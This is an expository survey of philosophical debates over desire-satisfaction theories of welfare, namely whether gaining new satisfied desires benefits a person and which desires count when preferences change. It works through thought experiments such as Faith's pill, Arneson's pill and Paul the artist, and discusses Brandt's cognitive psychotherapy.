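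Dietz turns the slogan into two views about welfare. On the proactive view, acquiring a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person. On the reactive view it does not, and promoting someone's welfare means satisfying desires they already have, in some sense. The reactive view still allows a new desire to benefit someone indirectly. If Ruth's doctor gets her to love swimming, a reactive theorist can agree that this is good for her because it helps satisfy her existing desire to be healthy.

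Dietz thinks the disagreement is about whether welfare is objective or subjective. If the proactive view is right, satisfaction is a good that people should acquire whether or not they want it, much as pleasure is in hedonism. That is odd for a desire theory, which philosophers usually treat as the leading subjective account of welfare. On the reactive view, there is no such good to acquire, and people should just try to get whatever they already want.

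### The case for the proactive view

Many everyday cases support the proactive view. Introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that they will come to love seems to benefit them, even if they had no desire for it beforehand. Someone who hardly cares about anything seems to be missing something, even though they have few desires that could be frustrated. Dietz also sees some reason to treat satisfied and frustrated desires symmetrically. Giving someone a desire that will never be satisfied seems to harm them, so one would expect giving them a desire that will be satisfied to benefit them.

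The reactive view also has trouble explaining why death is bad. On the usual account, an early death is bad for someone because it deprives them of the good things in a longer life. On the reactive view, these include only the satisfaction of desires the person already has, and some people have hardly any desires about their long-term future. Dietz's examples are a newborn infant, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover. Each might go on to want and get a great deal, but the reactive view implies that missing this is no loss to them if they die now. Few people could believe this about the infant, and this implication is probably the most serious difficulty for the view.

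### The case for the reactive view

Kate and Parfit's addict are the standard cases in favour of the reactive view, but a more general argument also supports it. Philosophers often say that beliefs must fit the world, whereas the world must fit desires. Someone who rearranged the world to make his beliefs true would have misunderstood what beliefs are for. Dietz suggests that, in the same way, satisfying one's desires by arranging to want what one can easily get may look like "a kind of cheating". The comparison is suggestive, but taken strictly it would imply that a man cheats when he stops wishing to be taller, though nobody would call that cheating.

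The philosopher Connie Rosati held that what is good for a person must suit her, or be "made for" her. A proactive theorist can answer that the red tree suits Kate because she cares about it once she has taken the pill. In a passage that Dietz quotes, Rosati argues that this is the wrong kind of fit. Hypnosis, religious indoctrination or an operation by a mad neurosurgeon might make a woman care about things that could still be as alien to her as things she is incapable of caring about. Rosati says it would be truer that "she has been made to fit them" than that they fit her.

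If Rosati is right, Railton's requirement that a person's good must engage them needs a limit on how they came to be engaged. But both desire theorists and perfectionists can take her advice. Perfectionists think a person's good lies in fulfilling her nature, and the philosopher David Sobel notes that they too make it depend on what she is already like. Rosati's examples are also all drastic. The friend with a new hobby has come to care about something new, but it would be strange to say that anyone had made the friend fit the hobby. Rosati's point seems to count more against some ways of creating desires than against creating them at all.

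### The Song of Roland

The reactive view is hard to turn into a full theory. Dietz tests the attempts on the case of a woman hypnotized into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic. A reactive theorist denies that giving her this desire benefits her, even if she is sure to get the book. But once she wants it, getting it seems good for her. She has a reason to buy it, and anyone who cares about her has a reason to give it to her. Under the principle Dietz calls Post-Acquisition Benefit, getting something benefits a person who has already acquired a desire for it.

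His other principle, Bystander Benefit, concerns someone who cannot affect whether the hypnosis happens but knows it will. If this bystander orders the book today, so that it arrives after the woman has begun to want it, he benefits her too. It seems irrelevant that he acts before she has the desire. Dietz thinks even people attracted to the reactive view should accept both principles, since in each case the woman's desire is a settled fact for whoever decides about the book.

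Dietz uses "benefits" to mean "raises the total for her whole life", and for simplicity he ignores the strength of desires. The woman scores 0 if nobody hypnotises her and nothing else changes, a if she is hypnotised and gets the book, and b if she is hypnotised and doesn't get it. Both principles require a to be greater than b. The reactive view requires a to be no greater than 0. The simple theory sets a at +1 and b at −1, which satisfies both principles but makes the hypnosis a benefit if she gets the book.

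### Antifrustrationism

The obvious way to meet both requirements is to set a at 0 and leave b at −1. This is Fehige's own view, antifrustrationism. On this view, frustrating a preference is bad for a person, but satisfying one is never good in itself, so having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer compared this to a ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying the preference cancels it. The hypnotist who also supplies the book therefore leaves the woman no better or worse off than she was before.

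The drawback of antifrustrationism is that no life can score above 0. A perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person than never having been born, and a life with one unsatisfied desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, as does David Benatar, a philosopher known for his pessimism about being born, but Dietz expects most people to hesitate. He adds that the case for the reactive view was not pessimistic, since people can worry about hypnosis and alienation without having a low opinion of life. He also objects that antifrustrationism keeps the structure that reactive theorists wanted to escape. It treats frustration as an evil to be avoided whether or not people care about avoiding it as such, just as a negative form of hedonism would treat pain.

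Antifrustrationism has a further problem in cases like Ruth's. The simple theory ranked satisfying her ambition above removing it, but antifrustrationism ranks them equal, since either would bring her from −8 to 0. On this view, a teacher can no longer raise Ruth's score by adding desires for things she already has, but he can do her as much good as anyone could by deleting her original ambition. Zinke's preference adjustment machine could likewise do everyone as much good as possible by deleting their unsatisfied preferences, and it would not need its fish to do so.

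### Value in the satisfaction or in the thing desired

Satisfaction itself may not be what is valuable. Rabinowicz and Österberg disagree about this in their joint paper on preference utilitarianism, *Value Based on Preferences* (1996). Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which the satisfaction of people's preferences has intrinsic value. Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which the states of affairs that people prefer are valuable. If Kate wants the tree to be red, Österberg would value her getting what she wants, while Rabinowicz would value the tree's being red. On Rabinowicz's view, Kate's desire explains why the red tree is valuable but isn't part of what is valuable.

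They connect the two interpretations with two ways of taking up a moral point of view. A spectator stands back from everybody's concerns and wishes people well without sharing their aims, so he wants them to get what they want. A participant imagines being each person in turn and takes over that person's preferences. From the inside, a person is attracted to the thing they want, not to the satisfaction of that want. McNaughton and Garrard (1996), who reviewed the paper, find the argument about the participant plausible but not the one about the spectator. They object that no one can learn what a good life consists in by standing back, and they see no reason why a person who cared nothing for what people want should still care whether they get it.

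The object interpretation looks promising for a reactive theorist, because giving Kate a desire for a red tree does nothing to make the tree red. But the theorist must still say whose preferences determine which things are valuable. Rabinowicz answers that they are the preferences people have, after reflection, in the actual world. If we prefer that the rain forests survive even in a world where nobody would care about them, their survival would be valuable in that world, although it would satisfy no one's preference there. McNaughton and Garrard object that this is no longer utilitarianism, which is concerned with how well lives go. They quote the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who similarly complains that the view is really an objective list, with preferences only determining what is on it.

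Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, applies the distinction to individual welfare and sides with Rabinowicz. If Ronnie wants to dance at a party, the dancing appeals to him, not the more complicated state of both wanting to dance and dancing. Van Weelden argues that a properly subjective theory should therefore count the dancing as what is good for Ronnie. But he allows that the two views may agree about how well off anyone is, since each satisfied desire can raise a person's welfare by the same amount on either view. In that case, Kate's welfare still rises when she takes the pill. Placing the value in the object of a desire rather than in its satisfaction avoids this result only if the theory also restricts which desires count.

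### Counting only actual or only present desires

One such restriction, called actualism, judges every life a person might have led by the desires they have in their actual life. Suppose the hypnotist leaves the woman alone. Hypnotising her and giving her the book would not have made her better off, because none of her actual desires would have been better satisfied. Now suppose he does hypnotise her and buys her the book. She actually wants it, so getting it benefits her, as Dietz's two principles require. But the hypnosis still doesn't count as a benefit, because if he had bought her the book without hypnotising her, she would have had what she actually wants and done equally well by the actualist's standard.

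Dietz is not satisfied with this. While the hypnotist is deciding, he knows that the woman will benefit if he creates the desire and won't if he doesn't, which is what the reactive theorist wanted to deny. It is also implausible that he would have benefited her by giving her a book she would never have wanted. Eden Lin has pointed out an even stranger result, that actualism can count a person as well off in a life where every desire she has in that life is frustrated.

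Heathwood also describes someone who sticks to familiar food that barely excites them. They have no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine, although they would eat it eagerly if they did. Actualism implies that the usual meal is better for them. It also implies that the Brand-New Life is worse than your present life if you turn it down, but better if you accept it. Parfit had rejected this way of judging because it implied that an evening with *King Lear* and an evening at the party were each better than the other.

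A different restriction excludes future desires. On this view, it is false before the hypnosis that getting the book will make the woman's life go better, but it becomes true once she wants the book. This is consistent with Post-Acquisition Benefit but not with Bystander Benefit, since the bystander orders the book before the woman wants it. The restriction is also a poor guide to prudence, because saving money is good for people who will want it later, even if they don't care about it now. And it would be odd if the value of a whole life, with every event in it fixed, depended on when someone assessed it.

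Dietz also considers excluding desires that arose in the wrong way, or counting only desires the person would endorse on informed reflection. He thinks neither restriction captures the reactive view, because people could still become better off by acquiring satisfied desires that meet it.

### The choice-relative theory

Dietz suggests that what matters is the hypnotist's control over whether the desire will exist, which the bystander lacks. The desire's being in the future can't be what matters, because both are considering the same future desire at the same moment. Dietz builds this idea of control into a theory he calls choice-relative desire satisfactionism, on which satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the perspective of a given evaluator at a given time, only if the desire's existence does not depend on what the evaluator does at that time.

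When the hypnotist is deciding whether to hypnotize the woman, her desire for the book depends on his choice. From his perspective, satisfying the desire would therefore not benefit her, so he has no reason of that kind to create it. The bystander cannot affect whether she has the desire, so from the bystander's perspective, ordering the book would benefit her. After the hypnosis, she has the desire whatever the hypnotist does next, so from then on he too would benefit her by sending the book.

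| Theory | Does the hypnosis benefit her? | Does the book benefit her once she wants it? | Does the bystander benefit her by ordering it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | Yes, if she gets the book | Yes | Yes |
| Antifrustrationism | No | Yes, by cancelling a debit | Yes, by preventing a debit |
| Actualism | No, though she would otherwise have received no benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Excluding future desires | Not judged beforehand | Yes | No |
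| Choice-relative theory | Not from the hypnotist's perspective when he acts | Yes | Yes |

The choice-relative theory does what Dietz designed it to do, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks. It makes how well someone's life goes depend on whose perspective we take and when. Since people differ in their power to influence one another, a man could be doing well from his neighbour's perspective and badly from his wife's. The theory also yields the reactive answer only from the perspective of the person about to create the desire. From a bystander's perspective, the hypnosis makes the woman better off. The hypnotist can look back on it as a benefit, and so can the woman, who had no control over it. She may even correctly look forward to it as a benefit while the hypnotist correctly denies that it is one. Dietz calls this "a weird kind of paternalism", and it is far from what people have in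 mind when they object to hypnosis on grounds of autonomy.

### Reasons without welfare

Someone might give up on a reactive theory of welfare and make a claim about reasons instead. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes that people have self-interested reasons only to promote what they desire independently of the action they are considering. In his example, an athlete can pursue his Olympic dreams with mixed success or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily achieve. Dorsey grants that the pill would raise the athlete's welfare, but denies that he should take it as a matter of self-interest.

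Dietz agrees that the athlete should not take the pill, but thinks Dorsey has misread the case. Dorsey says that it would be a terrible tragedy to be content with shuffleboard, and anyone who believes this presumably also believes that the pill would make the athlete worse off. The example therefore does not support the idea that a person can have a self-interested reason to choose the life in which he is worse off. Dietz argues that defenders of a proactive theory of welfare must accept its unwelcome conclusions about both how well off the athlete would be and what he has reason to do.

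Dietz concludes that the reactive view is attractive but that every way of stating it has significant drawbacks. He suggests that its supporters can still say that an athlete may have a reason to be true to himself, and that other people may have a reason to respect his autonomy, where neither reason has to do with his welfare. But if the proactive view is correct, a large enough gain in satisfaction, and so in welfare, will outweigh these reasons. Dietz also warns that if the reactive view fails, desire theorists may lose some of their best arguments. They argue that their theory fits the person, respects autonomy and avoids alienation, but these ideas seem to support only its reactive form.

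### Later replies

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, accepts the proactive conclusion and argues against Dorsey that self-interest is indifferent between changing one's desires to fit the world and changing the world to fit one's desires. He looks for cases without distractions such as mind-altering pills and impressive achievements. In one, a man called Riesen must paint his new house white or grey. The paints cost the same and last equally well, and he has never had a view about the colour of a house. He now prefers white but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it for longer, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. If a desire cannot count in favour of the choice that produces it, Riesen ought to pick white now and would be mistaken to think further. Heathwood finds this implausible because he thinks either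 course would serve Riesen's interests equally well.

In his other case, Steven lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, and will stay there for life. He has major depression, which either of two drugs would cure completely. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't currently care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He should clearly take Drug C. But he would prefer cold weather only if he took that drug, so on a view like Dorsey's the preference cannot count in the drug's favour. The choice-relative theory faces the same problem if it ignores all desires that depend on Steven's choice.

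The case counts against ignoring such desires altogether, but it does not establish the proactive view. Drug W would leave Steven wanting warm weather for the rest of his life and never getting it. An antifrustrationist, who holds that new frustrated desires are bad and new satisfied ones are neutral, would therefore also choose Drug C. We can separate the two positions by adding a third drug that cures the depression and leaves Steven indifferent to the weather. The proactive theorist must say that Drug C is better for Steven than the third drug because it gives him an extra satisfied desire. That seems right if he would enjoy the cold, but Drug C may then be better because of the enjoyment rather than the satisfied desire.

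Neither Riesen nor Steven has much to lose, since one has only a passing preference for white paint and the other doesn't care about the weather. But Ruth has wanted to play the violin well for years, and a new love of the ukulele would replace that ambition. Even if creating a desire and satisfying it benefits a person, a theory of welfare still needs a rule for how much weight to give the old desire once she no longer has it.

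## Which desires count when a person's desires change

*Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey 2018) describes Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She has the skill and training, and only one last set of tests remains. She could take the tests, or she could take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to stay an Earth-bound pilot. If she took the pill, she would lose something she cares about, whereas Kate's pill only gave her a new wish about a tree.

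Yu also stipulates that Faith would pass the tests, that she has no present wish to be a pilot, and that the new desire would be exactly as strong as the old one. The simple theory then implies that she would be equally well off either way. If prudence, which concerns what people ought to do for their own sake, requires only that they make themselves as well off as possible, Faith has no reason to prefer the tests to the pill, though most people think she does.

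### Welfare scores and prudential orderings

Dorsey accepts that the two lives would be equally good for Faith but denies that she has equal reason to choose either. He distinguishes a person's welfare score, which is how well off she is overall, from her prudential ordering, which ranks the things that would benefit her at a given time. In a desire theory, this ordering ranks what she wants by how much she wants it. Faith's ordering includes being an astronaut but not being a pilot. Dorsey holds that her reasons come from the things in the ordering and not from the score, so she has reason to take the tests and none to take the pill.

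The pill would satisfy none of Faith's current desires. It would make her want what she already has. In a passage that Yu quotes, Dorsey says that such an act "simply grants the status of good to particular states of affairs". He therefore calls changing one's preference ordering aprudent, meaning that no prudential reasons count for or against it. Dorsey adds in a note that Faith does two things when she takes the pill. She changes her desires, which is aprudent, but she also passes up the chance to become an astronaut, which is imprudent.

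Dorsey counts a person's past and future orderings as well as her present one. If Faith took the pill, being a pilot would be on every ordering she had from then on, and Heathwood points out that these could easily outweigh the earlier ones. Taking the pill would then make it the right choice. Dorsey therefore ignores any desire that depends on the choice itself, as in the case of the athlete.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, described an account of welfare that would support the same verdict without separating prudence from welfare. On this account, a person's future good is what he would now desire if he could foresee and fully imagine the results of every course open to him. Because Faith now desires the astronaut's life, that life is better for her. As Heathwood notes, someone who accepts this account can still believe that people always have most reason to do what is best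 for them. The drawback is that Faith's present desires determine how good her life will be decades after she has lost them.

Heathwood thinks that Faith has equal reason to do either. He changes her story to resemble Riesen's choice of paint. In his version there is no pill, but Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought a little longer. Dorsey again seems to have to say that thinking further would be a mistake. Heathwood suspects that people judge the original case differently partly because Faith has had her ambition for a long time.

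His version is a problem for Dorsey, but it may differ from the original in an important way. Someone who is still making up her mind usually wants to go wherever her thinking leads. If Faith changes her mind by reflecting, she gets the thought-through decision she wanted, but she need not want a drug to decide for her. How long she has had her ambition may also be relevant, since people who object to the pill may be objecting to the loss of something she has cared about for years.

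### Reasons to change what one wants

Yu argues against Dorsey that people sometimes do have prudential reasons to change their preference orderings. Suppose you like Japanese food and have never tried Burmese. You would rather eat Japanese tonight, but if you tried Burmese, you would want it far more than you have ever wanted Japanese. That seems to be some reason to try it. In another case, you want to be a violinist rather than an engineer, but you have great talent for engineering and none for music. As a violinist you would struggle to pay your bills and think badly of yourself, whereas as an engineer you would be happy and comfortable. Yu thinks you have some reason to want to be an engineer instead. He finds the point clearest for the man who wants to be taller, because nothing could ever satisfy that desire.

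These cases are less decisive than they look. Anyone choosing a restaurant probably wants to enjoy the meal, and the would-be violinist presumably wants self-respect and enough money to live on. Dorsey can say that trying Burmese food or taking up engineering serves desires the person already has. He can say the same about the man who wants to be taller if that man also wants to stop being miserable about his height.

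Dorsey considers a harder case, in which someone has an unachievable whim, doesn't much care about it, and could take a pill to prefer something achievable instead. He does not share the intuition that this person should take the pill. He adds that welfare scores might provide very weak reasons, which could settle what to do about whims but not about ambitions. He also doubts that a preference someone would give up so readily expresses their values in the way a plausible theory of welfare requires. But if scores provide even weak reasons, a large enough difference in score might provide a strong one, and Dorsey would then need to explain why Faith should refuse a pill that would give her vastly more satisfaction.

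### The desires that Faith's story leaves out

In his own solution, Yu keeps the link between prudence and welfare and denies that Faith would be equally well off. He suggests that readers fill in her psychology from their own and credit her with the usual hidden desires against losing an ambition. Such desires need not be conscious, and Faith has one if she is disposed to be upset at the thought of losing her ambition or to avoid whatever would extinguish it. Yu says that people also want to avoid artificial changes to their minds. His evidence is that most of us would rather recover from a mental illness through talk therapy than through pills, even if the pills had no side effects.

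He also thinks Faith wants a meaningful life. He relies on the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who holds that a life is meaningful when it is fitting for the person to feel proud of it and for others to admire it. Someone who sets a goal, works for it and reaches it has such a life. If Faith gives up just before the last tests, for no apparent reason, she has much less to be proud of. Any one of these desires is enough to break the tie in favour of the tests.

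This is a persuasive explanation of why people react to the case as they do, but it is weaker as protection for Faith. Hidden desires make it harder for a pill to give her the higher total by replacing an ambition. The pill can still do so if it creates a strong enough new desire or deletes the hidden ones as well.

Yu accepts that the same solution can also favor taking the pill: Faith ought to take it if she happens to want to shed the desires central to her identity. That seems right if she has thought about it, but less so if someone talked her into this wish the week before, and Yu's theory does not distinguish the two cases.

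### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would immediately remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It costs nothing, and he can be sure that it would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. The simple theory therefore implies that he should take it, however happy his present life is.

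According to Arneson, the problem with such a bargain is that the new desires are for worse things. Yu notes that a desire theorist cannot accept this explanation, because on that theory the objective worth of what people want makes no difference to their welfare. Arneson himself once defended a version of the theory as a public standard of welfare that would leave each person to decide what was worth wanting.

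But the explanation may be incomplete. Yu reports Dorsey's observation that, in Faith's case, the pill would still seem a mistake if being a pilot were objectively just as good as being an astronaut. We could likewise change Arneson's pill to give him a passion for reading science. He would live modestly on his savings, reading happily all day, and never think of Sam. Few people consider learning about the world worthless, but many would still think something bad had happened to him. The remaining objection is that the pill discards attachments he already has.

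### Preference-affecting views

A preference-affecting view is an attempt to build this objection into the account of what is better for a person. It extends the reactive view, which gives no weight to creating satisfied desires, to cases of loss. On this view, frustrating Arneson's old attachments makes things worse for him, and the strength of his new enthusiasms is not enough to make up for it.

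Such views differ over which preferences count. On one version, only preferences that exist now count. On another, the preferences that count are those that will exist whatever we choose, including many future ones. Arneson's coming interest in his own old age would count, but tastes that only the pill would produce would not. Defenders of this second version can answer the point that people are often wrong about their own good. Someone who spends his pension at thirty neglects wishes he will have anyway, whereas Arneson, if he refuses the pill, will never have the wishes for television that it would have produced.

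A critic might accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but say that nobody may slip it into his drink without his consent. Defenders of preference-affecting views find this odd, because the prohibition would protect him from something good for him. Under a rule that only restricts what each of us may do, a bystander would also have no reason to stop someone else from drugging Arneson, or to move the pill before he swallowed it by accident. The critic can add such reasons, or point out that violating people's consent destroys trust and usually turns out badly for them. These are good grounds for caution in practice, but they don't explain why the pill seems bad for Arneson himself, even when we set aside its effects on trust.

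One could also reply that the two sets of desires are too different to compare, so the pill makes Arneson neither better nor worse off. But then his friends would have no reason to be sorry, for his sake, that he had swallowed it.

Like the reactive view, preference-affecting views have trouble with the death of an infant who has hardly any desires yet. They also tend to give less weight to preventing human extinction, because the missing satisfactions of people who would never exist are not a loss on these views. A compromise would give new satisfied desires some weight but require the gain to pass a threshold before it could justify discarding old attachments. This would rule out trading Sam for a slightly more satisfying life with television, but the gain from a powerful enough pill would still pass any finite threshold.

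A view that protects existing preferences faces a further difficulty after Arneson takes the pill. He now loves television and has no wish to go back. These desires will persist unless somebody interferes, so the view protects them too. Giving him an antidote against his will would then be bad for him for the same reason that the pill was. Whether the pill improved his life seems to depend on whether we ask before or after he takes it.

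### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

To examine this dependence, Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes between limited and extended preferences. A person's limited preferences rank situations while her preferences stay fixed. Her extended preferences also rank having one set of preferences against having another. Two gourmands who agree about every dish on the menu have the same limited preferences about food, but one might gladly give up his taste for fine dining in exchange for a love of music while the other would not.

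Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences are too important for a theory of welfare to ignore. Someone devoted to ending world poverty wants to remain devoted to it, and a loving partner takes steps to keep that love alive. A person who ranked possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy could not be committed to anything in this way.

Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's preferences and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve measures how well each life satisfies Paul's extended preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. For Paul the artist, the best life is that of a successful artist with an artist's preferences, which gets 1, and the worst is that of a struggling artist with a banker's preferences, which gets 0. His preferences about gambles determine the values in between. For example, if he is indifferent between his present life and a gamble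 with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, his present life gets 0.8. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's preferences only 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would consider it the best life possible and give it 1.

We might judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it. Becoming a banker then counts as an improvement, since it raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This method always matches Paul's view of his life at the time, but it gives no weight to his present wish to remain an artist. By this method, helping him lose his love of art would benefit him more than helping him keep it, because a banker's desires are easier for him to satisfy.

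We might instead judge every life Paul could lead by the preferences he has now, as an artist. Becoming a banker would then lower his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose he becomes a banker and somebody later offers to turn him back into an artist. This would be a great improvement by his old preferences, but Paul would be appalled, because he now thinks he has the best life possible. Voorhoeve objects that this approach judges him by values he no longer holds.

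The scale gives everyone's best possible life a score of 1, so comparing Paul the banker's 1 with the artist's 0.8 assumes that their two best lives are equally good. This raises the same problem as comparing different people's preferences, since Paul's two rankings may have as little in common as those of two strangers. Harsanyi believed that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences, which would give the artist and the banker a shared standard. Greaves and Lederman argue that his claim is false if it means only that people would agree once they were fully informed and made no errors in reasoning.

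### An inconsistency in the standard

In some cases people would be content with whichever life they chose. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who is choosing between a post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever she chose. In other cases people would be discontented either way. For example, a bachelor might know that if he marries he will acquire exacting ideals of marriage and wish he were single, and that if he stays single he will wish he were married.

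Bykvist shows that unstable preferences can cause a worse problem than leaving us without an answer. Two principles look obvious to a desire theorist. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it. The second is that life A is better for her than life B if she would prefer A to B whichever of them she lived. Suppose her attitudes would be as follows, with positive numbers for favouring a life, negative numbers for disfavouring it and 0 for indifference.

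| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives life B | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she lives, she prefers A, so A is better for her. But she would be indifferent to A while living it, so A is not good for her, and she would favour B while living it, so B is good for her. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so the two principles contradict each other. Bykvist needs only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so the argument does not assume that we can compare the strength of her feelings across the two lives.

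Counting only well-informed preferences may not settle which desires count. When a person's possible selves disagree because of their ideals, full information need not bring them into agreement. Bykvist thinks that it sometimes would. A bachelor who only ever wanted a marriage he would favour may stop wanting to marry when he learns that he would not favour being married. But someone who thinks that marriage is sacred may want it whether or not he would like it, just as a person may want to be honest in future even if he no longer cares about honesty by then.

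Bykvist concludes that we should drop the principle about preferring A to B. On this view, how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, and how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. This removes the contradiction and is a sensible way to think about the philosopher and her fiddle, but it is much less comfortable when applied to pills. It implies that someone can improve a person's life by making that person favour it more, whatever Faith or Arneson thought of that life beforehand.

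For simplicity, though, Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. Faith's would not, because even if she takes the pill, the life in which she stays a pilot will include the years she spent wanting to be an astronaut.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

A natural compromise is to give some weight to the desires a person has at every stage of life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a decision by someone whose desires change rather like a group decision by their past, present and future selves. In his view, the person should choose by a weighted average of what these selves value, and the weights need not be equal.

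Suppose Ruth has wanted to play the violin well for twenty years and now does. Someone offers to replace her love of the violin with a love of the ukulele. She would prefer the violin before the change and the ukulele after it.

| | Life with the violin | Life with the ukulele |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth who loves the violin | 8 | 2 |
| Ruth who loves the ukulele | 3 | 9 |

We have to assume that a point means the same in both rows. Judged by her present preferences, the change would take Ruth from 8 to 2. Judged by the preferences she would have in each life, it would take her from 8 to 9. For a weighted average, let *w* be the weight of the years in which she loves the violin if she accepts the change, and 1 − *w* the weight of the years in which she loves the ukulele. If she refuses, she loves the violin throughout and the average is 8. If she accepts, it is

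2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

This is greater than 8 only if *w* is less than 1/7. If she has thirty years left and we weight by time, *w* is 20/50, or 0.4, and accepting gives 6.2, so Ruth should keep the violin. If she played badly and was miserable about it, she might rate her present life only 1, and the same average could favour the change. That fits the common view that people are sometimes better off losing a hopeless ambition.

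The result depends on how much the new Ruth loves the ukulele. If she would give that life 15 instead of 9, accepting comes to 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, and she should change. As long as the later years have any weight, a strong enough new desire will outweigh the old one. A limit on the scale would prevent this. If no life could get more than 10, accepting would give at most 6.8, and a Ruth who was doing well with the violin should not change. But a limit needs some justification besides avoiding this result, and it would protect only people whose present lives score well.

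Weighting by time also gives past selves surprising influence. In Voorhoeve's example, Paul has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. The weighted average implies that evening classes to revive his taste for art would improve his welfare, even if he has seen no value in art for a decade. The weights could instead depend on how much the selves have in common, so that Ruth gives little weight to a ukulele-playing self who shares none of her interests. This guards against sudden change but not gradual change. If Ruth's tastes shifted slightly each year, she would always have almost everything in common with her next self and could reasonably accept each small change, yet she would end up with a life she would have refused at the start.

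Another suggestion is to look at the history of each desire. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that desire theories give the wrong results for fleeting and long-standing desires unless they take account of how long a desire lasts and how strong it is on average. On this view, Faith's old ambition counts for more than a craving that a pill produces for an afternoon. The approach helps less if the pill's effect is permanent, since the new desire may last longer than the one it replaced.

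Voorhoeve concludes that no measure of preference satisfaction can fully respect people's own views of their welfare when their extended preferences change. He suggests a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and the development of one's abilities. The list would also include whatever enables people to keep or develop the tastes and aims they want to have. This would let us say that a pill harms Paul by taking away his control over his aims, even if it leaves him more satisfied. Critics usually object that such lists apply the same goods and weights to everybody, whatever each person cares about. Voorhoeve answers that such a list may respect people's own views as far as possible, since the preference theory cannot fully respect them either.

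Voorhoeve reaches this conclusion by considering only innocent changes, in which Paul's tastes shift through his friends, his surroundings or the passage of time. He says that a change caused by coercion, damage to Paul's ability to think or an unduly limited environment might discredit the banker's opinion of his own life. A desire theorist could then ignore that opinion and keep judging Paul's life by the artist's preferences, provided the theorist can explain which preferences such a history discredits.

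## Whether reflection or origin can rule out manipulated desires

A desire theorist who wants to discount desires produced by a pill or a hypnotist needs a way to identify them. Some philosophers ask what would happen to a desire if the person reflected on it knowing all the facts, while others ask how the person acquired it.

People can easily confuse the complaint that planting a desire wrongs someone with the complaint that satisfying the desire does them no good. Suppose Ruth's teacher secretly puts a mild euphoriant in her tea whenever she strums a ukulele. After some months, strumming delights her without the drug, and she no longer cares about the violin. Either complaint can be true without the other. Breaking a man's leg wrongs him, but the crutches a friend then brings still help him. Loving parents may, in good faith and without wronging their son, pass on a longing for a career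 that means nothing to him once he has it. A theory of welfare only has to settle whether strumming does Ruth good, though indignation at the teacher can easily influence the answer.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed the most detailed test of reflection in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Murphy (1999) quotes his view that something belongs to a person's welfare only if "that person would want it if he were fully rational". For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive, or result from, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, which doesn't require a therapist, the person considers information relevant to the desire and sees whether the desire persists or changes.

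Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of “Good”*, describes Brandt's process of cognitive psychotherapy. The person may use the science of the day, other facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. They picture each relevant item vividly and repeatedly. An item is relevant if it would affect particular desires, which excludes a thought so gloomy that it would dull every desire alike. Brandt called the process value-free because it makes no use of praise, blame, reward or anyone's prestige. A smoker who loses his craving by picturing what smoke does to his lungs has therefore undergone cognitive psychotherapy, unlike one who loses it because a doctor he admires looked disgusted.

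Brandt took the mechanism from the psychology of conditioning. A desire acquired through association may weaken when the person keeps thinking of its object without the associated reward. He expected four sorts of desire to fail the test. Some depend on false beliefs. Some come from generalising from an untypical example, as when a person bitten by one dog comes to dislike all dogs. Others are exaggerated because of early deprivation, like a drive for wealth that began in a poor childhood. The fourth sort, which comes closest to manipulation, consists of desires that parents, teachers or advertisers have aroused artificially.

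Brandt calls a desire or aversion artificial if it did not come from experience of the thing itself. For example, a young man may look down on a low-prestige job because his parents always spoke of it with distaste, although he would find the work satisfying. If nothing in the working day justifies their distaste, his aversion should fade once he has pictured that day often enough. If an advertiser has made someone long for a car by photographing it beside beautiful people, the same exercise should make that longing fade too.

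Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would not remove Ruth's desire to strum. She came to love strumming by doing it, so her desire is not artificial in Brandt's sense, and the fact that strumming now delights her can only strengthen it. The other sorts of desire Brandt listed may not fade either. A man who grew up poor may understand perfectly where his drive for wealth came from and still want the money as much as ever. If he does, the drive is rational by Brandt's definition, which requires only that a desire survive the therapy.

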